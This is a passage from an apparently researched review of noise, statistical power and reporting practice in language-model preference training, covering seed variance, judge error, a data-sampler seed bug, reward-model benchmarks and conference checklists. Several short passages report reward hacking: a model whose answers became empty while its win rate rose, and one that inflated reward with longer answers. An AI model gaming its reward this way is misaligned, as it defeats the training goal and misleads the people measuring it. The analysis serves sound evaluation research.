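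## How large is the noise between runs, and do papers report it?

Many of the gaps between algorithms are only a few points, and rerunning the same recipe can change a score by that much. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning encountered this problem before preference training became common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed by a statistically significant amount. Someone who labelled one group "baseline" and the other "new method" could have claimed an improvement.

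### Four sources of noise

| Source | What changes on a repeat | What reduces the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Order of the data, starting values of newly added parameters | More training runs |
| Sampled answers | The text a finished model writes for the same prompt | Several answers per prompt |
| Test prompts | Which questions the benchmark happens to contain | More prompts, or comparing both models on the same ones |
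| Judge error | The verdict on a pair of answers | More verdicts if the errors are random, a better judge if they are biased |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the second source from the third. The variance of a score is the sum of prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning a benchmark on the same questions reveals only prediction noise. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and each model always repeats its own answers. Repeating the test shows no variation, but with another 100 questions of the same kind, each score would typically move by about five points.

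Wang also counts variation from the training seed as prediction noise. This variation needs a separate remedy, because sampling more answers from one trained model does not show how a second training run would have turned out.

### The sampling error of a win rate

For $n$ prompts and a win rate $p$, with no ties, the 95% interval due to the choice of prompts is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

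For a win rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±9.8 points with 100 prompts, ±6.9 with 200, ±4.4 with the 500 in the first version of Arena-Hard and ±3.5 with AlpacaEval's 805. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts.

Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts to compare each of their algorithms with the SFT model. They chose that number with a power calculation, aiming for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. They don't say how large an effect they assumed, but a true win rate of 60% fits, since detecting it would take 194 prompts.

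Two trained models are harder to distinguish from each other than from the SFT model, because both win rates are uncertain. On summaries, GRPO won 75% of the time and REINFORCE with a baseline won 69%. If the two errors were independent, the six-point gap would have an interval of ±8.8 points. The paper reports one win rate for each algorithm and judge, but no intervals or number of seeds.

### What judge error adds

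A judge that is right with probability $a$ turns a true win rate $p$ into an observed one of

$$p_{\text{obs}} = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at 70%. At that accuracy, a true win rate of 60% appears as 54% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Every lead over 50% shrinks to two fifths of its real size, while the sampling error stays the same. With 200 prompts, the power to detect a true 60% win rate falls from about 80% to about 20%, and restoring 80% power would take roughly 1,200 prompts.

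The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes favour neither side. Under that assumption, a judge that is 70% accurate gives an expected win rate of at most 70%, even to a model that is better on every prompt, but GRPO scored 75%. The extra five points could be due to chance, to the judge being more accurate on these pairs than on the ones used to measure its accuracy, or to a bias towards GRPO's style. Using more prompts would not remove such a bias.

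When Spangher and colleagues also scored the models with a second judge, a 2B model, GRPO's win rate on summaries fell from 75% to 65%. REINFORCE with a baseline and IPO both reached 66% with that judge, so GRPO's first place on the task depends on the choice of judge.

### How much a new seed changes

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes measuring training noise by training the same recipe several times, changing only the seed, and treating the spread as the smallest difference worth discussing. In that 2026 study, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote. Li's comparison of 20 DPO losses gives a similar ratio. Over five seeds, standard DPO had a standard deviation of 2.27 points on GSM8K, compared with a sampling error of 1.4 points for a test of 1,319 problems.

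Other experiments found much less variation, or much more:

- *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, for a DPO variant that beat standard DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points. Noise of that size is no threat to the conclusion.
- In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two KTO runs from the same SFT model scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 four-event questions. Their overall scores, 47.8% and 50.3%, hide most of that gap. Two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall.
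- *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning after pretraining, estimates that about 99 seeds per method are necessary to establish a two-point gain, 44 for three points and 16 for five.

The last estimate comes from a standard formula for the number of seeds per method,

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between seeds, and the two constants stand for a 5% significance threshold and 80% power. The figures in *What Broke & Why* imply a $\sigma$ of about five points. With DPO's 2.27, a two-point difference requires 21 seeds per method. With 0.5, the formula gives a single seed, though nobody could know that $\sigma$ was 0.5 without running several. A rule such as "always use three seeds" can therefore be wasteful in one set-up and nearly useless in another.

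The seed also controls different things in different papers. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, it controlled the order of the data and the starting values of a small added layer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes repeating every stage, including SFT, with three seeds. In that study, DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on a later GRPO stage depended on the model and the measure. Repeating only the DPO stage doesn't measure any variation between SFT runs.

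### When different seeds give identical runs

Li found that changing the seed made no difference in most of OXRL's offline runs. Training on several processors usually involves PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the data and divides it among them. The sampler has its own seed, which is 0 unless the programmer passes another. OXRL never passed its training seed to the sampler, so every run used the data in the same order. With no other source of randomness, the runs made the same updates. For example, DPO at 1.5B scored 51.18% with all three seeds (42, 123 and 456).

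A paper could have presented those three scores as evidence of remarkable stability. After correcting the fault, Li trained the 1.5B models again:

| GSM8K, 1.5B, % | Before the fix | Three seeds after the fix | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.59 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 | 1.77 |
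| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.61 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 | 1.78 |

The order of the means did not change, but the original DPO and SimPO scores were higher than all three of their replacements.

At 3B, DPO scored 16.45% and 12.43% with two seeds. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 and suggests that training may become less stable as models grow. With two runs, this figure is half the gap between the scores, and the usual small-sample estimate, which divides by $n-1$, would be 2.84. Neither estimate is precise enough to compare with 0.61. The comparison of 20 losses also undermines Li's suggestion, because DPO's standard deviation there was 2.27 at 1.5B on the same task.

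Li did not repeat the 7B runs after the fix. The reported spread across those runs is zero for SFT, DPO and SimPO, even though LoRA normally starts from random values, which suggests that changing the seed did not change those values either. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B is therefore based on effectively one run of each.

Li warns that the fault may exist in other projects. It is easy to miss because the program runs normally. Scores that agree to the last decimal across seeds are a warning sign. Comparing the first few batches of two runs would expose the problem before a long training run.

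### What five seeds can detect

Li's conclusion that none of 19 alternative losses significantly beats DPO depends on the power of the test. With 19 comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05, about one would pass by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. That is a reasonable precaution, but it makes real effects harder to detect.

Suppose an alternative loss varies between seeds as much as DPO does, with a standard deviation of 2.27. The difference between two five-run averages then has a standard error of

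$$2.27\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} = 1.44 \text{ points}$$

With so few runs, a difference has to reach about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to pass the threshold. A true difference of nearly 8 points would pass 80% of the time. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, and that difference passed. AlphaPO, another DPO variant, scored 8.1 points below DPO, but the difference did not pass because AlphaPO's scores varied more than twice as much between seeds as DPO's.

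Li states that the design has 80% power to detect effects of one point or more, and equates one point with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.8. Cohen's $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so with DPO's standard deviation, one point is a $d$ of 0.44. An effect with a $d$ of 0.8 would pass the significance threshold only about 2% of the time, and a true one-point gain would pass it less than 1% of the time. Detecting a one-point gain with 80% power would take about 150 seeds per loss.

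The experiment makes it unlikely that any of these losses, with these settings, beats DPO by ten points. It provides little evidence about gains of two to four points, the range in which many new methods compete. A loss that truly added four points would have passed about one time in six. ORPO's measured lead of 4.1 points has a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.9 before the correction for 19 comparisons, so Li goes too far in describing the upside as noise. The experiment did not show that any variant is better than DPO, but five seeds are too few to conclude that none is.

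The accuracy spreads are also hard to reconcile with the training losses. Li writes that 12 of the 20 losses ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler fault. But all 20 have a non-zero spread in accuracy, from 0.60 points for ORPO to 5.13 for AlphaPO. Identical runs should produce identical models, and because Li used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, those models should also have produced identical scores, as they did in the main comparison. Perhaps the training-loss values come from runs before the fix and the accuracies from runs after it. If the evaluation varied instead, the standard deviations measure something other than training noise, and the tests compare the wrong quantity. The paper does not resolve this, so the 2.27 used in the power calculation may not measure training noise either.

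### Active selection against random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active preference learning, which aims to label the most informative examples, with random selection of pairs during online DPO. The active method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the DPO formula. Both methods had the same labelling budget and 625 training steps, and each combination of model, task and judge ran with three seeds. In each combination, the same judge provided the training labels and the win rate against the SFT model.

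Random selection had the higher mean win rate in 17 of 27 combinations. Active selection also took 20.2 times as long for each round of choosing pairs and updating the model. Four combinations show how much the verdict can vary, with the standard deviation over seeds after each mean:

| Task, judge, model | Win rate, random, % | Win rate, active, % | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
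|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7 ± 38.7 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | −11.5 ± 16.0 | −0.9 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.0 |

The benchmark columns give the change in average accuracy, in points, on seven standard tests of general ability. In the first row, the mean and standard deviation for random selection are consistent with two runs near 96% and one near 29%. A team that ran only one seed would probably have found the two methods tied, but could have found active selection ahead by 67 points, and neither result would have shown that one run in three collapsed.

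Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may protect fragile models from such collapses. Their harmlessness results fit this, but in the third row the active method has the very large spread and random selection is stable. With three seeds per combination, a method that collapses in one run out of five would show no collapse about half the time, so these data are too few to show which method is safer.

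The choice of judge mattered as much as the seed. For Qwen3 1.7B on harmlessness, active and random selection were within 1.2 points of each other under three reward models, but random selection led by 18.7 points under GPT-5-mini. Random selection also led by 4 to 7 points on UltraFeedback under all three GPT-5 judges, so the abstract's description of active selection as giving "negligible improvements" is too favourable.

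In one run with Gemma 2B and a safety reward model as judge, answers averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The win rate had nevertheless risen above 70%. More seeds or prompts would not have corrected that figure, but the benchmark scores and a quick look at the answers would have shown that it was misleading.

### What papers report

Nobody seems to have counted how many preference-training papers report several seeds or an uncertainty interval, so claims that "almost nobody" does, or that most now do, lack a firm basis. Individual papers differ widely. In the controlled studies already discussed, Mahadik and colleagues trained each DPO setting once, Huang and colleagues used four seeds, and Wolf and colleagues mostly used eight.

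Some conferences ask authors whether they report error bars, and authors interpret the question differently. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) answers no, because computing error bars would require too much computation. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) answers yes, because all its results are averages over ten seeds. Ten is an unusually large number of seeds, but an average alone does not show how much the runs varied. *PORT* (2026) refers to "the standard variance", which leaves unclear whether the number is a variance or a standard deviation, and whether it describes variation across seeds, sampled answers or prompts.

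A paper can be clear about noise without repeating its runs. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), on models that describe time series, reports that each configuration ran once, gives the seeds (including the sampler's), and states that its confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

### Is the cost a good reason to skip repeats?

*Step-Controlled DPO* cites expense, which is a weak objection for small models but a serious one for a university group working with large ones. Li's study of about 240 runs took 235 GPU-hours, or about $705 at $3 an hour. Five seeds each of DPO and one variant at 7B would take 60 GPU-hours, or $180. A 14B run took about 165 hours in Mahadik and colleagues' set-up, so the same ten runs would cost about $5,000, and a search over settings would multiply that.

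Repeating runs on smaller models saves compute, but the best settings for small models were often poor for larger ones, and the spread between runs may differ by model size. A small-model experiment can show that a gain is repeatable at that size, but a claim about a large model still needs at least a few runs of that model.

Paired tests require no extra training. Two models tend to do badly on the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt removes much of the shared variation. Wang found that on many accuracy benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is about as large as the variance of a single model's score. If the same held for win rates, the interval on GRPO's six-point lead over REINFORCE would shrink from ±8.8 to about ±6.2 points. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the noise further. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable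 difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Researchers can also pair training runs by seed. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares a new method with SimPO this way and reports gains of 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, keeping the seed used during development separate. The gains average 3.1 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 4.7. Three seeds were enough to distinguish the gain from zero, but not to tell whether it is closer to two points or four. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes using the same approach with five seeds to measure DPO's gain over SFT, which was much larger than its variation.

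Choosing among nine settings from early checkpoints uses less computing, by about 5.6 full runs, which a team could use for more seeds of the winner and the baseline. Wang shows that averaging five consecutive checkpoints can make a difference between two runs much clearer, but this is not a substitute for more seeds, because checkpoints from a single run all share one data order and one starting point.

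Repeating runs also takes less compute after a first screening. ORPO and DPOP, another DPO variant, had the two highest averages in Li's comparison. A new test of only these two against DPO could use a significance threshold of 0.025 instead of 0.0026. At DPO's measured spread, eight new seeds per loss would detect a four-point gain about 80% of the time. Those 24 runs at 1.5B would take roughly eight GPU-hours.

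## Which shared code, recipes and benchmarks could serve as common ground?

Extra seeds can show that a gain is repeatable within one group's set-up, but comparing gains across groups requires the groups to share some of that set-up. Existing proposals differ in how much they fix. A shared task fixes the prompts and preference data, a shared recipe fixes one complete procedure for producing a finished model, and a training protocol fixes everything except the part being tested. Reward-model benchmarks test only the model that supplies the reward, without training a language model.

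### Shared tasks

Two tasks recur throughout the literature: OpenAI's Reddit summarisation data (TL;DR) and HH-RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues and Spangher and colleagues used both. But sharing a task has not made results comparable. Two groups' win rates for PPO on HH-RLHF differed by about 35 points.

A fixed dataset also contains judgements only of the answers already in it, so groups that train online have to find their own annotators or reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) replaces the human annotators with language models that imitate them, so any group can have new answers judged by the same simulated annotators under the same instructions. Groups still choose their own starting model and settings. The results also depend on how well the simulated annotators match people, and they can be repeated exactly only while the same models are available.

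### Recipes that others can take apart

Li describes Zephyr and Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook, a public code repository, as practical recipes for single pipelines. Such a recipe gives a newcomer a working baseline, but it doesn't show how another loss would have performed in the same pipeline. Mahadik and colleagues write that published recipes, including Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's Smol Training Playbook (2025), report settings that worked for a particular model, dataset and reference policy.

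Recipes are more useful for comparisons when their developers release each stage separately, as the Allen Institute did for Tülu 3, because another team can then replace one stage and keep the others. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model and ran PPO with the institute's public training code, Open Instruct. Their best PPO model scored higher on average across nine tests than both the SFT model (54.1) and the released DPO model (60.3).

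This comparison is nearly controlled because PPO and DPO shared a starting model and preference data. But Malik and colleagues tried 17 reward models and reported the best checkpoint over various settings, whereas the DPO score came from one released model. PPO's lead may therefore partly reflect the larger number of attempts.

*Olmo 3* reports separate scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for its 7B and 32B models, which shows what each stage added. Mahadik and colleagues downloaded 2,152,112 SFT examples from its public Dolci datasets and discarded 207,771, nearly a tenth, because of missing or invalid content. Another team could handle those examples differently and still say it had trained on Dolci, so teams sharing a dataset also need to share the code that filters it.

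### What a new algorithm supplies to OXRL

To test a new algorithm in OXRL, a researcher writes only its loss function, because the rest of the code is shared. Li also fixed the model family, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and length of training.

The release contains the code, configuration files for every combination of algorithm and model size, an evaluation procedure with statistical tests, and all raw evaluation outputs. With the raw outputs, outsiders can check how much a score depends on the rule for extracting answers. Li also reports methods that failed. A 1.5B model trained with CISPO, an online algorithm, solved 5.2% of GSM8K problems, down from 31.2% before training.

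Fixing the code in this way removes one explanation for a difference between losses, but unsuitable settings, such as the β that Li used for SimPO, can still affect the results. A protocol could avoid this by fixing how many settings each method may try instead of the settings themselves.

OXRL is also less suited to methods that change something other than the loss, such as the choice of pairs. In its evaluation, the GSM8K prompts contained no worked examples for the 0.5B models but eight for the 1.5B and 7B models, so a change in ranking between 0.5B and the larger sizes could partly come from the prompt.

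A fault in shared code affects everyone who uses it. If several groups had adopted OXRL before Li found the seed fault, they could all have published identical runs as independent repeats. But a single correction would also have fixed the problem for all of them, which is harder when each group has its own program.

### Reusing logged DPO runs

Mahadik and colleagues released searchable records of their DPO runs. For every checkpoint they evaluated, the files list the training progress, the computing used and the scores on eleven benchmarks. Others can use these records to test a new rule for choosing settings without training anything. For example, a rule might stop all the runs at 20% of training, continue the best three and pick a winner at 60%. The records show where that winner finished and how much computing the rule would have saved.

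The runs and their evaluation took 11,849 hours on H100 GPUs, or about $36,000 at Li's price of $3 an hour. Mahadik and colleagues used the records to compare five search methods. Each Qwen3 model had been run at only 10 to 18 settings, so they fitted four statistical models to estimate the scores in between. With enough computing time for about 16 full runs, a method based on conformal quantile regression beat random search under all four fitted models. With enough for about two, no method was detectably better than random search. Both findings depend on how accurately the fitted models estimate scores between the real runs.

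The release leaves out the trained models and the cluster logs because of their size, so other researchers can't run the models on tests that Mahadik and colleagues didn't choose, such as one for refusing dangerous requests. To add a new loss to the comparison, they would first have to recreate the SFT models. Because each setting has only one seed, readers also can't tell from the records whether a rule picked a good setting or a lucky run.

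### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Testing every reward model in a full training run is expensive, so developers want to predict which one will work best. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a dataset of prompts, each with one better and one worse answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it gives the better answer the higher score. Its leaderboard also includes DPO models, which score answers using the reward implied by the DPO formula.

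Malik and colleagues made the successor harder by offering four answers, only one of them correct, in five of its six subsets, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. These subsets cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, "Ties", has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one of the correct ones.

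RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Many earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the tests on which developers later evaluate the finished model, which can make a benchmark look better at predicting results than it is. Leading models on the first RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

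In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge models trained using different reward models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark right or wrong.

Frick and colleagues selected nine reward models to find out which scores predict a good result. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked answer became the preferred one in a pair. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn position in the ranking, the same position for all nine reward models. The researchers then used DPO to train one copy of Llama on each set of pairs and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena. Users compared them with one another and with three unaltered Llama models, casting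 12,190 votes without seeing the models' names.

The best copy reached a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, which gives the best a 56% chance of beating the worst. The original model was rated 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement, even though all nine were popular and had scored well on RewardBench.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on the human votes best predicted the final ratings, with an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. But the 0.77 comes from only nine models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures on the same nine models before identifying the best ones, so the true correlation is probably lower.

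The paper calls this training RLHF, but it was offline DPO, so the language model could not find new answers that exploited the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may need a reward model with different qualities.

### Does a higher benchmark score give a better model?

The answer depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, a finished model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. This leaves less room for over-optimisation than PPO does.

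In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-n and PPO in a simulation. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. Accuracy on RewardBench data predicted the results better for best-of-n than for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results. Matching the prompts to the intended use helped less than one might expect. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the results on mathematics.

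Malik and colleagues found a similar difference with real reward models. Across 113 of them, RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the results of using the model to pick the best of 16 answers. In the PPO runs, low scores identified the weakest reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results.

Some of the top-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO because they were built from a different starting model than the one PPO was training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the top-scoring one.

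| Study | Benchmark | Reward models | Use | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | RewardBench data | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 (rank) |
| Wen and colleagues | RewardBench data | 10 | PPO, no KL penalty | 0.61 (rank) |
| Frick and colleagues | PPE | 9 | Labels for DPO | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a later paper on reinforcement learning, is less encouraging. It reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily improve the Arena-Hard result, and that the reward model's resistance to exploitation mattered more. With a 7B reward model, the language model raised its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72B reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a competition mathematics test was about 3% higher.

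*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on two reward models with almost equal benchmark scores but opposite effects in training. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within 0.6 points of each other on RewardBench 2, PPE's human votes and HelpSteer3. Lai and colleagues used each to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but Qwen3-8B's average score on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and fell with RRM-32B.

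Across their reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the final result, and accuracy on PPE's votes only 0.22. These figures seem to cover seven reward models, and RRM-32B has a large influence on them. Recalculating from the published scores of the other six gives correlations of 0.66 and 0.65. Accuracy may therefore be a reasonable guide among reward models that behave normally, but may not reveal which one will ruin a training run. Developers may care more about avoiding that model than about ranking the others correctly.

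Lai and colleagues propose a stricter score for reward models that write a justification before choosing an answer. The score counts a choice only if the justification is also sound. It clearly separated RRM-32B from Qwen3-14B, and its correlations with the final results were between 0.92 and 0.96. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference justifications and judged whether the reward models' justifications matched them. Lai and colleagues also trained four of the seven reward models themselves, two of them to satisfy a criterion very similar to the new score. A test on reward models from other developers would be more convincing.

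### Use by other groups

Use of the reward-model benchmarks has spread well beyond the groups that built them. Wen and colleagues and the Nemotron-Cascade developers used RewardBench, and Lai and colleagues used RewardBench 2 and PPE. But groups often change the benchmarks they adopt. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes using the first 130 examples in each RewardBench category for training and the rest for testing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out RewardBench 2's Ties subset and sets aside another 500 examples for development, which reduces the test set from 1,865 examples to 1,263.

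Such changes can greatly affect the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' paper and 90.1% in Lai and colleagues'. Lai and colleagues dropped the Ties subset, but that explains little of the difference, since Gemini averaged 79.2% on the other five subsets in the original results. They also split each four-answer question into three separate pairs. A model that judges each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the best of four answers only 73% of the time. Both papers call the benchmark RewardBench 2, so a reader could mistake the difference for progress.

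There is much less evidence of independent use for training protocols. Li published OXRL in March 2026, and the logged DPO runs appeared later that year, so other groups have had little time to adopt either. The results discussed here come from the protocols' creators. Mahadik and colleagues used JudgeArena for two of their chat benchmarks, but David Salinas is an author of both papers, so this isn't independent use.

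### The case against a single benchmark

Once a benchmark becomes the standard, developers have a reason to tune their methods to it. Malik and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in the first RewardBench. Scores on the old and new versions were closely related for reward models they had trained themselves but less so for models from elsewhere, which could mean that some developers had optimised for the old version.

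Benchmarks also become less able to distinguish models as the models improve. By 2026, most of the models that Lai and colleagues tested scored around 90% on their version of RewardBench 2. Benchmark organisers can add new questions, and Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect fresh votes from Chatbot Arena at any time. But scores on new questions can't be compared with old scores unless someone retests the old models, which requires access to them.

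A single benchmark would probably use small models to keep costs down, but algorithm rankings can change with model size. Very small models may also be hard to evaluate consistently. Mahadik and colleagues had two LLM judges rank the same nine DPO settings on chat quality. The two rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for models from 1.7B upwards, but at −0.27 at 0.6B, where the choice of judge could have decided which setting won.

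These are good arguments against relying on one small model and one test, but weaker ones against a fixed protocol, which can require several model sizes, datasets and kinds of evaluation. As a guide to the cost, Mahadik and colleagues used 556 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 an hour, to train and evaluate nine DPO settings with UltraFeedback at 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. Comparing two losses on two datasets would cost four times as much. Evaluation took nearly half of the hours, partly because they scored intermediate checkpoints, so a protocol could save money by scoring fewer of them.

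A broader protocol also gives researchers more results to choose from. Three sizes, two datasets and eleven benchmarks produce 66 comparisons between two methods. Even if the methods were equally good, about three of them would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The protocol would therefore have to specify in advance how to combine the scores and which result counts as the main one. Requiring every group to publish all 66 comparisons would let readers check whether a claimed gain appears across sizes and tasks or only in the few cases a paper highlights.

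## Which reporting rules exist or have been proposed, and what do developers disclose?

A shared protocol would require groups to publish the same facts about their runs, but most preference training follows no shared protocol. What readers learn about it therefore depends on conference rules, proposals that researchers and companies can ignore and, in the EU, the law.

### Conference checklists

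NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist for every paper. They answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. The questions cover hyperparameters (settings such as β and the learning rate) and how the authors chose them, access to code and data, the computing resources used, and error bars. Authors who employed crowdworkers also have to report the instructions they gave the workers and how much they paid them.

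Authors may answer "no" on the NeurIPS checklist if they explain why. *Step-Controlled DPO* has no error bars because they would have taken too much computation, and the NeurIPS instructions give almost the same reason as an example of a proper justification. Readers can therefore learn from the checklist that repeat runs are missing, but it puts little pressure on authors to do them.

Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences use a checklist that is more specific on some points. Authors state whether they describe their hyperparameter search and the best values they found. They also state whether a result is a mean, a maximum or a single run, and which settings they used in existing software packages. If people annotated the data, the checklist also covers the annotators' instructions, recruitment, pay and basic demographics.

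A paper could satisfy both checklists and still leave out much of its method. Suppose it compares DPO with a new variant on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 supplied those ratings and another team collected them, so the authors can mark the questions about annotators as not applicable. They can report a β of 0.1 without saying whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities. If they tuned the variant's settings but copied the baseline's from Zephyr, they can still truthfully answer that they describe their search. Neither checklist has a separate question about the version of the LLM judge, the model used as the opponent or the treatment of ties, although a careful author would include these in the test details.

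Some papers instead include a reproducibility statement in the authors' own words. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) states that the paper and appendix include all implementation details, hyperparameters and training procedures, and that the code and scripts are public. Public scripts are more useful than a "yes" on a form. But the authors themselves judged that the details were complete, and the statement doesn't mention seeds or the number of settings tried for each method, so readers have to search the appendix and code to see whether these are reported.

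### The disclosure list of Casper and colleagues

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) propose disclosures specifically for RLHF. They want companies that train models for high-stakes or safety-critical uses to disclose eleven kinds of detail to the public, auditors or both. Several involve red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

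| Part of the pipeline | What a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | Pretraining data; how it selected and trained annotators; how it chose the examples they judged; the type of feedback; checks on quality and agreement |
| Reward model | The loss, including how it treats disagreement; test results, including red teaming |
| Trained model | Test results, including red teaming and tests for risky abilities such as deceiving people |
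| Safety measures | Audits; expected risks and failures; plans for monitoring and correcting failures |

The list is meant to help outsiders assess risk. For example, a company would describe how it selected annotators so that outsiders could judge whether some might be malicious, unrepresentative or unqualified. Some items would also help a team reproduce the work. If a company disclosed how its loss function handles disagreement between annotators, the team would know whether the company trained on individual votes or majority labels.

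But the list leaves out β, the learning rate, the code version, the seeds and the stopping rule. A company could disclose all eleven items and another team still couldn't tell why the company's model outscored a rival's. The list also predates the wide use of DPO, which has no separate reward model to test. A developer using DPO would have to apply the two reward-model items to the DPO loss and the reward it implies.

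Casper and colleagues did not turn the list into a form, and they regarded how best to document such risks as an open question in AI governance. They noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had put similar questions to OpenAI, but only after problems with ChatGPT. There is little sign that any developer has adopted the whole list.

### Questions about the reward model

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) concentrates on the reward model because companies test their finished language models heavily but rarely release or rigorously evaluate the reward models used to train them. Outsiders can look for weaknesses in a closed language model by using it, but they have no such access to a private reward model, which its owner may reuse to train the next language model.

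Their paper sets out questions about the model, the data and the optimisation. The model questions concern the effect of the pretrained model from which developers build the reward model. The data questions include who the annotators are, whether they follow instructions or their own values, and whether developers treat disagreement as noise or as information. Many of the paper's questions are topics for research rather than facts a developer could report. For instance, a developer could not state "the minimum number of people required to represent a population", but could state how many people took part.

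A reporting rule for RLHF could require learning curves, which plot performance during training. Papers on reinforcement learning usually include them, but Lambert and colleagues observe that RLHF papers often omit them and give only the final test accuracy. They suggest checking whether the reward peaks at the same time as the evaluation score. They do not say how many papers omit the curves.

A curve of the reward alone could mislead readers, as it would have in Huang and colleagues' two failed runs. Readers can detect over-optimisation only if a paper also plots the KL divergence and an independent measure of quality.

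The same paper unintentionally illustrates why readers need code as well as equations. It gives the reward model's loss as

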